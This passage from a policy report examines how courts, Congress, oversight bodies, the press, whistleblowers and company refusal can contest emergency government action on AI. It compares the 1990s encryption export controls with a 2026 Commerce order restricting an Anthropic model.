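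Courts also catch officials who rely on the wrong statute, as the steel and tariff cases show. This check depends on how precisely the legislature wrote the law. The Pentagon lost under a statute that mentions an adversary and won under one that mentions any person, although Anthropic's conduct was the same in both cases.

A missing hearing is easy to prove, and judges know what a fair hearing looks like, but the remedy may be small. A court can find the error harmless, as the D.C. Circuit did, or leave the measure in place while officials repeat the process properly, as it did with Hesai.

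Judges find it much harder to assess contested technical facts. Lin could reject the Pentagon's claims about Claude because the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account. If a government engineer had sworn that a supplier could hide a harmful change from the Pentagon's tests, Lin could not have settled the question without a trial, and deference would have favoured the government. The June order would have raised this problem immediately, because the two sides disagreed about how serious the reported weakness was. An independent technical finding, written when officials act, would give a judge something to rely on besides the two parties' claims.

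The other weakness is that courts are slow. Lin acted quickly by the standards of the courts, but some measures cause damage within hours. A judge can order the government to restore a service or return a seized data centre, but can't undo the disclosure once officials have copied a model's weights or learned how its safeguards work. For measures like these, review has to come before officials act, as it does when the police need a warrant to search a house.

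## How legislatures, the press and civil society contest emergency action

Courts act only if someone sues, but a legislator can question an official within days of an order, a reporter can publish it, and an engineer can refuse to carry it out. Of these three, only legislators can cancel the order, and only by passing a statute, but all of them can make it harder for officials to keep the order in place.

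### Committees and budgets

A congressional committee can request documents, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which legally require people to testify or hand over records. Subpoenas usually need the majority's support. If an official defies one, the Justice Department, which the president controls, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can sue instead, but that takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

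Export law gives the minority party an unusual right to demand information from the Commerce Department. Commerce must hand over "any information obtained at any time" under its export rules if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks for it. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren used this right in July to demand records about chip exports. The House members who wrote to Lutnick about the Anthropic order in June did not invoke it. Even if they had, Commerce might have argued that it had not "obtained" its evaluation of the models because it had produced the evaluation itself.

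Congress can also withhold money. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. But it let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that the work had moved to the NSA. Defunding is even less effective against an "is informed" letter, because sending one costs almost nothing.

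Legislators can still bargain over the rest of an agency's budget. When Kessler testified in July, his bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reports. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, which gives members regular chances to attach conditions.

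### Reviewers with access to secrets

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a senior lawyer who can read classified material and reports regularly on how officials use terrorism laws. The home secretary appoints the reviewer and must put the reports before Parliament. The reports can embarrass ministers, but the reviewer has no power to overrule them. From 2006 the reviewer, Lord Carlile, repeatedly said that the police should make less use of section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which let them search people without suspicion. In the year to March 2010 they made over 100,000 such searches, none of which led to an arrest for terrorism. Ministers suspended the power that July, after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it. The court cited Carlile's reports and noted that he had no right to cancel the police authorisations that allowed the searches.

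The closest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2014 report helped discredit the bulk collection of telephone records. It is meant to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 the White House demanded the resignations of its three Democratic members. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and Trump removed them. According to The Record, that left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board needs three members to start inquiries or finalise recommendations. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press that the board could not issue a report on facial recognition at airports, which it had been studying for several years.

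LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a judge ordered their reinstatement, as JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

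Williams said the board remained "open for business" and had lacked a quorum several times before. The Intercept (2017) described one such period that began when members left. But in 2025 the president, whose agencies the board oversees, removed the members himself. In April 2026 the board published a staff report on section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden as saying that the report called for more warrantless spying on Americans and that "no one should fall for it." The board replied that it had followed rules adopted in 2024, when it still had a quorum. Whatever the report's merits, a board with members from only one party is less likely to persuade the other.

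Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from inside, can also demand an agency's records and report to Congress, but cannot order the agency to change. In a 2007 audit that Congress had required, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused secret demands for telephone and financial records. An inspector general at Commerce could ask what evidence supported an "is informed" letter. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

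### Records requests, leaks and whistleblowers

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified material and trade secrets, and export law keeps licence applications confidential. Forethought suggests requiring agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. It also wants civil society groups to systematically request purchasing and deployment records.

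Leaks are faster, and they may be the only way the public learns of informal pressure. The Washington Post article *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that before the June order, officials worried that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and considered export controls. They held off after Anthropic withdrew the access. The government issued no order, so a court had nothing to review. But a leak shows only what the source chose to reveal, and the source may face prosecution.

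Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing through approved channels. Since 1998, intelligence employees have been able to take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general. For weeks in 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. Congress's intelligence committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general.

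Since January 2026, California has protected employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the state's AI safety law. This protection does not clearly cover an employee who reveals that an official has privately asked the company to delay a model. Forethought proposes making it easier for people in national security jobs to speak to Congress.

### Friends of the court

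People who are not parties to a case can file a friend-of-the-court brief if the court allows it. The judge doesn't have to respond, but a good brief can describe effects that the parties have overlooked or have no reason to mention. Several groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in its California case against the Pentagon:

- Microsoft, which invests in Anthropic and supplies the Pentagon, asked for a temporary block. It said contractors would otherwise have to change their products at short notice.
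- More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, called the designation arbitrary and said it would discourage debate about AI's risks. They pointed out that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and bought from a competitor.
- Former senior military officials argued that using the law this way weakened national security.
- Civil liberties groups concentrated on retaliation for speech.

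The employees' brief is particularly useful evidence because their employers stood to gain if Anthropic lost government business. At a hearing in March, Judge Lin quoted another brief's phrase, "attempted corporate murder", and said it looked like an attempt to cripple the company. She had clearly read the briefs, but she also had the government's memorandum and emails, so nobody can say whether the briefs changed the outcome. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic was unsuccessful despite outside support.

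Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting LeBlanc and Felten in the privacy board case. Legislators can tell judges in such a brief how they understand a statute, though it carries much less weight than an amendment to the statute.

### Refusal

A company or its staff can refuse to do what officials ask, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Refusal can stop a project if the government has no other supplier. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

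Staff have more influence if they act together across companies. Forethought suggests a coalition of AI researchers who would each pledge not to work on certain government uses. Individual pledges would avoid the antitrust problem that could arise if companies agreed on a boycott. The model is the Federation of American Scientists, which former Manhattan Project scientists helped found in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. But refusal is not always in the public interest, because engineers might refuse to carry out a justified shutdown of their own model.

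### How encryption controls were relaxed

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, because the government feared that foreign targets would use the software to hide from the NSA. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad.

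Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. The case made him a symbol for civil liberties groups, and supporters raised money for his defence. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, one of which appears in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book that readers could scan back into a computer, and the government did not stop exports of the book. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

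Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. It told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech. She then held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak.

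By the end of 1996 President Clinton had moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, so Bernstein had to challenge the licence requirement again. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999 by two votes to one, but withdrew the decision that September so that more judges could rehear the case. A federal judge in Washington had ruled for the government in 1996 in a case brought by an engineer, Philip Karn. The State Department had let him export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code.

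The export controls on encryption also put American companies at a disadvantage. For years they could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many combinations, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Foreign customers had little reason to buy American products that attackers could break so cheaply. By 1999 researchers had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

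Experts and legislators also pressed the government to loosen its controls on encryption. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended this in 1996. Thirteen of its 16 committee members held security clearances, and the committee concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. This answered officials who implied that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets. More than 250 members of the House sponsored a bill to relax the rules, but it never reached a final vote.

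The White House announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and new rules followed in January 2000. Companies could export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Anyone could publish source code online if they notified the government.

The source code rule closely matched Bernstein's claim, and it spared the government the risk of losing before the full appeals court or the Supreme Court. But no court had ordered the government to lift controls on finished commercial products, which mattered most to the industry. Lost sales and foreign competition better explain why it did so. Both pressures depended on people being able to copy the software and write equivalents abroad. If the controls had worked, the government would have had a much stronger reason to defend them, in court and against industry. I therefore think the government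 retreated mainly because the controls were technically infeasible and hurt commerce, while the courts influenced when and how it retreated.

Little of this applies to an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, and no user had a copy to pass on or print in a book. The speech argument is also harder to make, because Anthropic was selling access to a model whose weights it kept secret, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his own code. Open-weight models are much closer to PGP, because people can keep and share them after the government objects.

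Hosted models also face commercial pressure, and rivals may catch up within months. But encryption controls applied to a whole industry, which gave companies a reason to campaign together, whereas an order against one developer can help its competitors. The campaign against encryption controls also took most of a decade, while the June order lasted 18 days.

### The response to the June 2026 order

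The public response began on Sunday 14 June, two days after Lutnick's letter. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. It had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 150. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and, according to Fortune (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA AI officer.

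The signatories argued that the weakness Amazon had reported also existed in other leading models, so the order took a useful tool from defenders without stopping attackers. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Many signatories worked for security companies and had a commercial interest in access, but officials could test their technical claim.

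The administration defended itself the same day, with a senior official blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The official was arguing about whether the government could trust the company, and so did not answer the signatories' point about other models.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, which let outsiders check competing descriptions of it. Bloomberg's report had said that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters emphasised the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both were partly right, because Lutnick named that risk but gave no facts to support it.

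On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they said they relied on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts". They asked about the evidence and legal basis for the order, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the order. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

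At a hearing on 14 July, two weeks after the controls had ended, Kessler answered some of Congress's questions, including about the lack of an interagency review. He did not publish the government's evaluation of the models. Asked about public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

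Lutnick eased the order on the day the House members had set as their deadline, but the timing does not show that they caused it. Reddie reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June said appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners. He might have given that reason even if he had yielded to pressure, though Anthropic had in fact built a new safeguard. The researchers had asked him simply to lift the order, and he did so only after Anthropic had made wider promises. The documents show that the protest put a rival technical account on record and that Congress got a few answers, but not that either shortened the order.

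### Approval in advance

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban the executive from using AI in certain sensitive areas unless Congress has approved the particular system. These areas could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. The president would submit a detailed plan specifying the system, its safeguards, permitted uses and authorised users. Congress could amend the plan and approve it through an ordinary law. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

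The proposal is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. LawAI argues that if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. Legislators can't write rules for every design choice in advance, but they can judge a specific system and its test results. They could give their approval an expiry date or make it void if officials ignored a safeguard.

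LawAI would exempt narrow AI systems, as well as testing and development. The testing exemption is a weak point because an agency could run a prototype on real cases for years and call it a test. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit how long a test can last and how its results can be used.

LawAI accepts that the most compelling objection is that Congress is polarised, slow and short of technical knowledge. It proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with majority, minority and shared staff, so that neither party would depend on the executive's experts. The office would help with expertise but not with gridlock, which would block useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A frightened Congress might also approve too much, as it did with the Patriot Act.

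The proposal concerns the government's own use of AI, so it would not have covered the June order. It would cover only part of the Pentagon dispute, because the suggested list includes domestic surveillance but not autonomous weapons abroad.

### Plans after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, which will give them control of committees and subpoenas in January. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats will issue. They list three expected subjects of oversight: the administration's decisions on chip exports, including its dealings with Nvidia; AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents; and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. They do not list the June order, although an inquiry into chip exports would cover the same bureau.

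Congress has not settled who would run these inquiries. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer held off a challenger for the Democratic leadership who had backed a joint committee. A single panel could build expertise, but one company or agency would find it harder to win over several committees.

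House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

The new majorities could widen executive power as well as check it. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The bipartisan American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and deployment would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. If the government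 missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so officials couldn't block a model simply by prolonging its evaluation.

### Who gets heard

All these channels favour people with money and contacts. Anthropic's technical staff spoke to officials almost every day after the June order, according to iTnews. A small developer might have no one in Washington to call, and a company that depends on one product might run out of money before a committee holds a hearing. Most users each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, even if their combined loss is large.

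People abroad have even fewer options. They cannot vote for members of Congress, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Their governments can complain, but the administration reportedly refused to exempt even Britain from the June order.

Lawsuits by rich companies can still protect other developers. If a large developer persuades a court to define "export" narrowly, a small one can rely on that ruling. A private settlement doesn't protect other developers, and may leave them worse off if officials come to expect similar promises from all of them. A person with little money can also contest a national policy, as Bernstein did in the encryption dispute, though he needed free legal help and a published rule to challenge.

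Legislators could make challenges to emergency orders less dependent on wealth. They could require agencies to publish at least a summary of each order, let affected users and small developers submit evidence, and pay an independent advocate to argue for people who cannot see the classified material. They could also require a standing reviewer to report on the orders' effects abroad. These measures would take some time and money. Well-funded companies might also falsely claim to speak for their users, so submissions should disclose who paid for them.
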